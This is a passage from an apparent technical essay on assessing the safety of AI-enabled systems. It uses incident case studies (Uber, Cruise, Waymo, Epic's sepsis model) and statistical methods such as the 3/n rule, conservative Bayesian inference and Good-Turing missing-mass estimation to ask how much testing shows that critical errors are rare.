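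Uber relied on its operators to cover this gap. In autumn 2017 it had reduced the number in each car from two to one. While the car was moving, the operator in Tempe spent about a third of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

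Pulling over after a minor collision often makes sense for a driverless car, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had designed its cars to do this. The cars could also make an emergency stop, and the software chose between the two based on its estimate of the collision's severity.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed.

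The Cruise car had tracked the woman and the other car correctly and predicted a path for each, but its planning did not account for a collision between them. The woman landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact, and concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The Cruise car started to brake half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

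The collision software then used the woman's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had been hit. That position was wrong because she was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, so the car pulled over and dragged her.

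By then the car had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover should have ended. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the woman about 20 feet (six metres). It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

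The dragging required two errors at once. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recognised a frontal impact, and it would already have been in an acceptable place to stop if the map had been correct. Testers who tried each error separately could have seen the car stay still both times. A test that combined them would have exposed the problem, but testers would have had to identify both errors beforehand.

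The software had trouble classifying the woman, but unlike in Tempe, this did not affect what it did after the collision. Cruise had programmed the collision software to treat everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution, but the software still needed to locate the person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

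The design therefore accounted for collisions with pedestrians, but the software misjudged this one. The public analysis does not establish whether Cruise's testers had tried a similar case and misjudged the result, or had never tried one. A person trapped under a car is easy to imagine. It was harder to foresee that the software would locate the person beside the car while map data also counted in favor of moving.

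### Waymo: many cars waiting for the same helpers

Engineers often multiply probabilities to estimate the risk that several things fail at once. If two cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck, the chance that both do is 1 in 1,000,000, provided the failures are independent. If both run the same software and meet the same problem, the chance that both get stuck may be close to 1 in 1,000.

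On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

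Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in answer to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending employees far more requests than normal, and employees took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

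A small rise in requests can cause long delays. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes a minute. At 65 requests a minute, there is hardly any queue. At 75, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an assistant. The true figures for that evening are not public, but any service with a fixed number of staff has such a limit.

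Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free the cars in a particular order. It added that this is difficult if the company's methods treat each car as independent.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 Waymo vehicles were in the area.

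Besides the traffic jams, workers had to retrieve at least 63 Waymo cars by hand, and at least three cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo's hotline for first responders was overloaded, as were its remote assistants. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency workers once waited 53 minutes on hold.

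The design model therefore included dark traffic lights, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The company had misjudged how its procedure would work when hundreds of cars needed help over the same few hours, or had not tested it on that scale. To find the problem, testers would have needed to simulate the fleet and the staff together, because a single car tested at one dark light would have asked for help and quickly received an answer.

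Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), it can also notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars don't have to send a request at each dark traffic light. This prevents much of the overload in a power cut, but the assistants could still be overloaded if a different event caused many cars to send requests at once.

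Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. It also reports that both state regulators were looking into the incident and that one, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was already drafting regulations. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

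### Sepsis alerts: more alarms from fewer patients

In the three road cases, somebody could see that something had gone wrong, but a hospital warning system can change its behaviour much less visibly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals use a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that calculates a sepsis risk score from each patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high.

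Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, counted these alerts around the time the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, so alerts per patient rose by a factor of 1.43/0.65, or about 2.2.

One possible explanation is that hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain part of the rise in alerts per patient, but not the rise in the total. Suppose a hospital has 20 very ill patients, who together set off eight alerts a day, and 80 routine patients, who together set off two. If it sends half of the routine patients home, it has 60 patients and nine alerts a day. Alerts per patient have risen by half, but the total has fallen from ten to nine. For the total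 to rise by 43%, patients who set off more alerts must have arrived, or those already there must have become sicker. COVID-19 is an obvious candidate, since it can cause fever and rapid breathing, as sepsis does.

Some of the extra alerts may have been useful, since severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis, but a count of alerts doesn't separate these from false alarms. Even correct alerts take up staff time, and the increase came when hospitals were preparing for a surge of patients. Staff who receive too many alerts may start to ignore them. Larwood and colleagues describe a similar risk in an imaginary airport, where controllers stop looking at a scheduling system's advice after repeatedly failing to understand it.

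A high temperature is a valid entry in a patient's record whether it comes from a bacterial infection or a new virus, so the software had no error to report. A nurse who received one alert could not tell from it that the overall alert rate had doubled, because seeing that required comparing the totals over time.

COVID-19 was absent from the design model because the disease was unknown when Epic developed the software, so testers could not have collected records of COVID-19 patients in advance. They could have foreseen a more general event, a sudden change in the mix of patients, which the National Academies describe as a common cause of errors in medical AI. They could have simulated an epidemic of severe flu and counted the alerts. This would not have measured the model's accuracy for COVID-19, but testers might have been able to warn hospitals about the extra work.

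### What the cases cannot show

After an accident, it is easy to identify the test that was missing. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later recreated the Tempe crash on a closed course, using a dummy that pushed a bicycle. The same model of Volvo with its factory braking system switched on avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the car would have braked in time. By then, its engineers knew which situation the software had to handle. Before the crash, a woman pushing a bicycle would have been one scenario among many, along with people in wheelchairs, people carrying furniture and children on scooters. These results do not show how well the repaired software would have handled those other scenarios.

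Parts of the system outside the AI component also contributed to these failures, so testing that component alone would have missed much of what went wrong. In Tempe, the classifier's mistakes became deadly partly because engineers had chosen rules that discarded an object's previous positions and delayed braking. Cruise's car moved off partly because of a mislabelled map. Waymo's cars recognised most of the unlit traffic lights correctly, and the trouble came from having too few people available to answer the cars' requests.

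Outsiders depend on companies for much of the evidence about failures. A law firm's review, which Cruise published together with Exponent's analysis, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on the day after the accident. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video at these meetings but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The review did not find that the staff had meant to mislead anyone. Less serious errors attract far less scrutiny, so many may never become known outside the company.

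These cases do not establish a failure rate. The Cruise accident was the first in which one of the company's cars injured a pedestrian, after more than five million miles. If the true rate were one such injury per million miles, the chance of no more than one in five million miles would be about 4%. If it were one per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one would be about 5%. Cruise's record therefore does not clearly rule out either rate, although they differ by a factor of 100.

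Dividing Waymo's 1,593 long stops by the 7,000 dark traffic lights its cars crossed (about 23%) does not give their failure rate at dark lights, because some of the stops had nothing to do with traffic lights. For Tempe, the number of trips along the route is known, but calculating a failure rate would require counting the jaywalkers Uber's cars met and checking how the software classified each one. The cars continually recorded video of their surroundings, so Uber had much of the material for such a count before the crash.

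## How much testing would show that critical errors are rare enough?

Cruise's record up to October 2023 was compatible both with one injured pedestrian per million miles and with one per 100 million. More driving would have narrowed that range. For a system that has not failed yet, testers can use a short formula to calculate how much a given number of tests narrows the range.

### The 3/n rule

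If a system fails each test with probability p, and testers draw n tests independently from real use, the chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, the system will pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so testers who see 300 passes can rule out failure probabilities above about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n passes in a row is about 3/n.

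As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that this system has a 95% probability of being better than the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be good before testing.

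A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so testers need nearly 60% more tests to support the same claim. For the braking car, passing all 60 combinations of speed, path, light and obstruction would give a limit of about 5%, or one missed pedestrian in 20. Even that limit would be unjustified, because the testers chose the runs to cover the combinations rather than sampling them from everyday driving.

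### A billion hours and 275 million miles

The best-known target for critical systems comes from civil aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive it from the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 10^8 to 10^9 flights of about 90 minutes each, so catastrophic failures must occur no more than about once in 10^9 hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, testers would need 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, which is over 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or over 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

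The target for cars is less strict. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

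This calculation assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile, and that the cars and the way people use them don't change. Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, stressed the second assumption but defended the conclusion in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The calculation also assumes that nobody dies, but even a car half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

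Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out how many miles testers would need if they allowed for failures:

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate (no failures seen) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
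| The rate is better than the human rate, if it is in fact 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the cars have an 80% chance of passing if they really are 20% better than people. At the assumed death rate, about 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, the test would take 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a long test may end up comparing cars with an outdated standard.

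In 2016 Kalra and Paddock called such mileages impossible to reach before release, and they knew of no fleet as large as 100 cars. Under the same assumptions, the 829 Waymo cars that drove through San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 could cover 275 million miles in about a year and a half, but would still need more than 60 years to cover 11 billion. But those cars already share the streets with the public, so most of the evidence comes after release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many autonomous vehicles were on the road.

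It takes far fewer miles of driving to test rates of crashes and injuries than rates of deaths, because deaths are much rarer. A developer can show within a few million miles that its cars don't injure people more often than human drivers do.

### Repairs and backup versions

In practice, engineers repair each fault they find and expect the program to become more reliable as a result. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether such a prediction could replace most of the testing.

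They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They assumed that this improvement would continue, and applied it to a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second and must have a failure probability of no more than 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight. To meet that limit, engineers would have to remove 23 faults. The last fault would cause failures so rarely that they would wait about 340,000 years to see one. Across the six programs in the experiment, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

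Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the system for 6,380 units of time, and a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units, and the estimate had risen to 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

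A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. This problem is worse for AI components, which developers usually repair by retraining. Retraining can produce a model with the same score but different failures, so a strict tester would have to restart n from zero for every new version.

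Developers of self-driving cars have their own version of the growth curve, which shows human drivers having to take over fewer times per mile over time. Zhao and colleagues consider extrapolating this trend useful for planning, but not a sound basis for safety claims.

Another idea is to build a very reliable system from several less reliable versions. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same task, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. At one run a second, the probability that the system fails in an hour is about 10^−8. Butler and Finelli calculate that this probability could be as high as 10^−2 if the failures are not independent.

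Testers can't easily check independence either. If joint failures happen once in 10^7 hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal any. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models trained in the same way also fail together. All 50 of Lockfisch's medical models sometimes gave the same wrong answer.

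Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the same target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. An emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, might qualify if a computer can generate realistic inputs and judge the answers. The exception doesn't cover a car's pedestrian detector, which handles many images every second.

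These papers dealt with handwritten software, but their arithmetic uses only the number of tests and failures, so it also applies to neural networks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but also notes the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way.

### How much can prior evidence save?

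All these calculations assume that testers know nothing about the system beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Yet aircraft enter service and have a very good safety record. Their makers combine tests with a detailed understanding of the design, which gives them reason to believe that it contains few faults.

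Bayesian statistics can combine the two kinds of evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that makes the system look worst after the tests.

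Zhao and colleagues proved what this worst prior looks like. If there have been no failures, it puts the probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to establish, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by testing. To reach a confidence c that the rate is no higher than p, the number of failure-free miles must be about

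n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

Take p as the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, c as 95%, and ε as one death in 10 billion miles, about 100 times safer than human drivers. The required mileage then depends on θ as follows:

| Confidence before road tests that the car meets the goal | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
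| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence, the required test mileage falls from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 69 million. With 50%, the method reduces the mileage by almost nothing, and with 95%, the assessor already has the confidence that the tests were supposed to provide. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make road testing feasible if people already have relatively high confidence in the vehicle.

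How much the method can safely reduce testing therefore depends on how well the evidence supports θ. If an assessor claims 90% prior confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, and stops testing after 69 million miles, the final confidence is about 68% instead of 95%. For the aviation target, the method doesn't reduce testing enough even when the prior confidence is justified. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than one in 10^9 hours, testers would still need about 95,000 years.

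Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to gather the evidence in stages. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also be free of failures. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 hours of use in the first year then needs only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing beforehand. A first year without failures supports the second, when more copies are in service, and so on. They cite a critic of this approach, Koopman, who points out that early users bear a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but argue that the risk is acceptable at every stage if sound prior evidence supports the first.

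For an AI-enabled system, Zhao and colleagues suggest getting such evidence from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops a car without using machine learning, which engineers can verify by ordinary means. They would estimate θ partly from the share of similarly verified systems that later turned out to be free of faults, and supplement this with simulated driving. This is reasonable for a subsystem that stops the car when the software crashes. It is much less convincing for missed pedestrians, because a subsystem that prevents those must also detect pedestrians, which Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge is difficult without AI. They also consider it currently infeasible to understand AI components as well as traditional assurance requires. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore least useful for the AI components, which testers understand less well than the rest of the system.

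### Cats, dogs and the test distribution

Everything so far has assumed that the tests are random samples of real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses a simple example to show how the choice of test cases can distort the measured accuracy. A classifier labels 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures correctly, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% overall. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. A second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy in use is (4 × 95 + 3 × 85)/7, or 90.7%. The first tester overestimated the accuracy, and the second would have rejected a classifier that meets the promised 90%.

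More pictures would not have helped, since a million each would only have let the testers measure the same 94% and 86% more precisely. Because both testers had photographed cats and dogs, they could have corrected their results by weighting the score for each animal by its real frequency. A tester with no pictures of dogs could not make this correction, because they would have no score for dogs to weight.

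The effect is larger for critical errors, because the failures may be concentrated in a small part of the domain. Suppose a detector misses half of all pedestrians in wheelchairs and no other pedestrians. If one in 1,000 pedestrians it encounters in use is in a wheelchair, it misses one pedestrian in 2,000. But if only one in 100,000 pedestrians in the tests is in a wheelchair, testers will measure a miss rate of one in 200,000, which underestimates the true rate by a factor of 100.

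### An operating domain with probabilities attached

Wiesbrock proposes writing down the test distribution as part of the description of the operational design domain. The description is an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. His main example is a self-driving train that must detect obstacles. The ontology includes tracks, signals, crossing roads, stations, woods, weather and other vehicles. It divides each property into classes, such as short and long sections of track, or calm, weak and strong wind. Choosing one class for every property gives an abstract test case.

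Next, the modellers assign probabilities to the combinations of properties. They could not fill in a table for every combination, so they start with how often each property occurs. Weather records show how often it snows, and railway statistics show how many lines are urban or high-speed. The modellers then describe how the properties depend on each other. A dependency can be strict, such as no snow in hot weather, or a tendency, such as fewer sharp curves on high-speed lines. Modellers can set how strongly each tendency holds. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the separate frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible.

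Testers draw abstract cases from this distribution and turn them into concrete ones. If a case includes a "fast" vehicle, for example, they might pick 87 kilometres per hour from a range of 50 to 150. A simulator can then render the scene as images for the detector.

Wiesbrock's rule is that modellers should keep dividing the domain until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. He admits that this can hardly be done systematically, and it may be especially difficult for a neural network, because nobody knows in advance which differences between cases affect its behaviour. He argues that a rough model is still better than none, and reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than selecting combinations evenly.

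With a distribution in place, testers can set a stopping rule in advance. In one version they estimate the failure rate to within a margin d and accept the system if the estimate is below the permitted rate by more than d. A second version also protects the developer of a good system. Testers choose a permitted failure rate p₀ and suppose that the true rate p is about half of it. They then choose a probability α of wrongly rejecting such a system and a probability β of wrongly accepting one that fails at the rate p₀. The number of cases must be at least

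n = [z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p − p₀)²,

where z is the matching value from the normal distribution, 1.645 for an error probability of 5%. If p₀ is 1% and both error probabilities are 5%, testers need about 3,130 cases and should accept the system if it fails no more than 22. The 3/n rule would need only 300 cases, but it tolerates no failures, and a system with a failure rate of 0.5% would pass just 22% of the time. The tenfold increase is the price of a test that good systems usually pass.

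Stricter targets require many more test scenes. Wiesbrock mentions a requirement that the train detect 99.9999% of people on the track. By the same formula, testers would need about 31.5 million scenes with a person in them. Few railways could photograph and label that many, so he recommends combining the method with simulation. The result then also depends on how realistic the simulated images are.

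A system can also have an acceptable average error rate but work badly for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 10^8. It misses one light-skinned person in 10^10 but two dark-skinned people in 10^8. If the groups are equally large, the average is about one in 10^8, and the detector meets the requirement. He concludes that testers must show that the system meets the required rate for each group separately, by drawing cases from the distribution restricted to that group. The same reasoning applies to conditions such as night driving or heavy rain, and each separate claim needs its own full set of tests.

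So far Wiesbrock's group has made only exploratory use of the method, in a railway research project, and has yet to compare it in detail with conventional testing. The published model is also simple. Its cars do not slow down as they approach a level crossing, and many of its frequencies are placeholders. Weather frequencies are easy to estimate because meteorologists have kept records for decades, but nobody has comparable records of how often people lie on railway tracks or carry mattresses across them. The method makes guesses about frequency visible, so a customer or regulator can dispute them. This is an advantage over a test set whose proportions nobody recorded.

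Representative sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures. A situation that makes up one case in 100,000 will probably not appear among 3,130 random cases. Testers looking for failures in such situations still have to stage the situations themselves.

### Required failure rates and AI error rates

In 2020 Lohn compared the failure rates that safety standards allow with those that AI components achieved. Aviation standards allow between about one failure in 1,000 hours for minor functions and one in 10^9 hours for the most critical. Car standards allow between about one in 10^6 hours at level A and one in 10^8 hours at level D. The best image classifiers of the time made more than one error in 100 images. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36 million in 1,000 hours, so it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make only one error in that time. That would meet aviation's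 most lenient level, but the most lenient level for cars is 1,000 times stricter.

The comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. As Lohn acknowledges, the levels apply to whole functions, and engineers can build a reliable function from less reliable parts. Accuracy on separate photographs also does not measure how often a car would miss the same pedestrian in many consecutive images, which is the error that matters for braking. Lohn notes that the classifiers already outperformed people on the same photographs, and that critical systems have long allowed for human error.

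Lohn's error rates are out of date because classifiers have improved. In the June 2025 revision of their report, however, Bloomfield and Rushby still judged AI components unreliable enough to be "a significant source of component failure" in the systems that use them. This is an expert judgement without a measured rate, so it does not show how much of the gap remains.

Even if a component reached the required accuracy, it would be hard to show that it had. To support an accuracy of 99.999997% by the 3/n rule, testers would need to run it on about 108 million labelled images without a single error. If the people labelling the images make one mistake in 10,000, nearly 11,000 of the labels will be wrong. The labels, which serve as the test oracle, would then have an error rate thousands of times higher than the component's.

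### Use outside the sampled distribution

Suppose a share u of real use lies outside the distribution from which testers drew their cases. The overall failure probability is then (1 − u)p + uq, where p is the failure probability inside that distribution and q is the failure probability outside it. More tests from the same distribution lower the upper bound on p but have no effect on u or q. If u is one in 10,000 and the system fails in half of those situations, uq is five in 100,000. Even if testers ran a billion sampled cases without a failure, which would put the upper bound on p at three in a billion, the system would still fail more than 16,000 times as often as that bound.

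The size of u depends partly on where the tests come from. Cars on public roads meet unmodelled events at their natural rate. If cars drive 275 million miles without a death, those miles include any unmodelled events that occurred, so Kalra and Paddock's bound covers such events as long as the roads stay much the same. It doesn't cover a new city or a new kind of vehicle on the road.

Tests drawn from an ontology are more limited, because an event that the modellers left out has a probability of zero in their distribution and will never appear in a sample, however large. Prior evidence can have the same gap. If engineers verify a safety subsystem against requirements that omit an event, their confidence θ does not account for it. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to cars that move to a new environment, but the assessor must supply beliefs about how the old and new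 failure rates are related. Nobody has experience on which to base such beliefs about an unmodelled event. At most, testers can try to estimate u from how often their tests still find something new.

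## Can testers estimate how much they have not seen?

Testers can estimate how much they have missed by counting how often each type of event has occurred. If many types in a log of road encounters appear only once, there are probably many others that haven't appeared yet. If every type appears dozens of times, the next encounter is unlikely to be of a new type. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the idea to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

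The missing mass is the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. Its Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. If a test fleet logs 2,000 encounters with other road users, and 60 types of encounter appear exactly once, the estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. About 60 of the next 2,000 encounters should then be of types that are not in the log.

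This works because each encounter can be removed from the log and checked against the other 1,999 as if it were new. Its type is missing from the others only if it was the sole encounter of that type, which is true for 60 of the 2,000. In general, a type with probability p appears exactly once in n observations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all types gives Σp(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations.

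Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, showed that for large n the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the probabilities of the types. With 2,000 encounters, the typical error is therefore no more than 1.8 percentage points. A more exact formula for the squared error also uses f₂, the number of types seen twice:

[2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]/n.

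If 25 types appear twice, the typical error is about half a percentage point, and the fleet's testers could reasonably report a missing mass between 2% and 4%.

An error of half a percentage point is tolerable when the estimate is 3%, but not when testers want to know whether the missing mass is below one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible distribution. If no type in the log appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though a type with a probability of one in 2,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 2,000 encounters.

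The 3% is also not a failure rate, because it doesn't measure how often the car makes a critical error when it meets a new type.

The estimate helps testers judge whether more driving would find most of the remaining hazards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible if there are very many rare ones. For example, suppose 1% of encounters are hazardous in each of two cities. The first city has ten types of hazard, each with a probability of one in 1,000 per encounter, so a fleet will almost certainly have met them all after 10,000 encounters. The second has 10,000 types, each with a probability of one in a million. After 10,000 encounters there, types the fleet has never met still account for 99% of the probability of meeting a hazard. The fleet's log will contain about 99 hazards seen exactly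 once, a sign that many more remain.

This kind of estimate also matters for certification. Evaluation under ISO 21448, the standard for vehicles that fail without a fault, includes judging whether the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

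### What counts as a type?

In ordinary software, a type can be a path, roughly the sequence of steps an input makes the program carry out. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzers, tools that generate huge numbers of test inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as a new type, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

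AFL's inputs are not independent samples, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that found new paths. Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate in tests on six programs, but building on earlier inputs can make coverage jump suddenly. Ten minutes into the run on libjpeg-turbo, a related formula predicted that statement coverage would reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. All these estimates apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

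Program paths are of little use for testing a neural network, because it runs the same statements for almost every photograph. Testers have to divide situations into types instead, and their estimate of how much they have not seen depends on how finely they divide them. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort 9,841 three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They did this three times, producing 64, 128 and 253 categories.

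They then calculated how many scenes a collection needs to have a 95% chance of including every known category, plus an imaginary new one that makes up one scene in 1,000. The new category alone requires about 3,000 scenes by the 3/n rule. The totals were 3,853 scenes for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. Their 9,841 scenes were more than enough for 64 categories, but only about a third of the number needed for 128. One very rare category could explain the jump between 64 and 128, since the 3/n rule gives nearly 30,000 scenes for a category that appears in only one of 9,841.

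Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. If there are too few, a category may contain very different scenes, and a car that handles one scene may fail in another. They also balanced their data so that lane changes made up about two-thirds of the scenes, which means the category frequencies do not match those of real traffic.

### Blind-spot mass

A type that testers have seen once or twice may be almost as risky as one they have never seen. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to types with few examples. They call each type a state and define blind-spot mass as

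B(τ) = Σ P(x), added up over all states x that appear fewer than τ times in the data,

where P(x) is the probability of the state in use. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. With τ = 5, it also includes states with one to four examples. A further version weights each state by how serious an error would be, so that a device meant to detect falls can count a missed fall more heavily than a missed walk.

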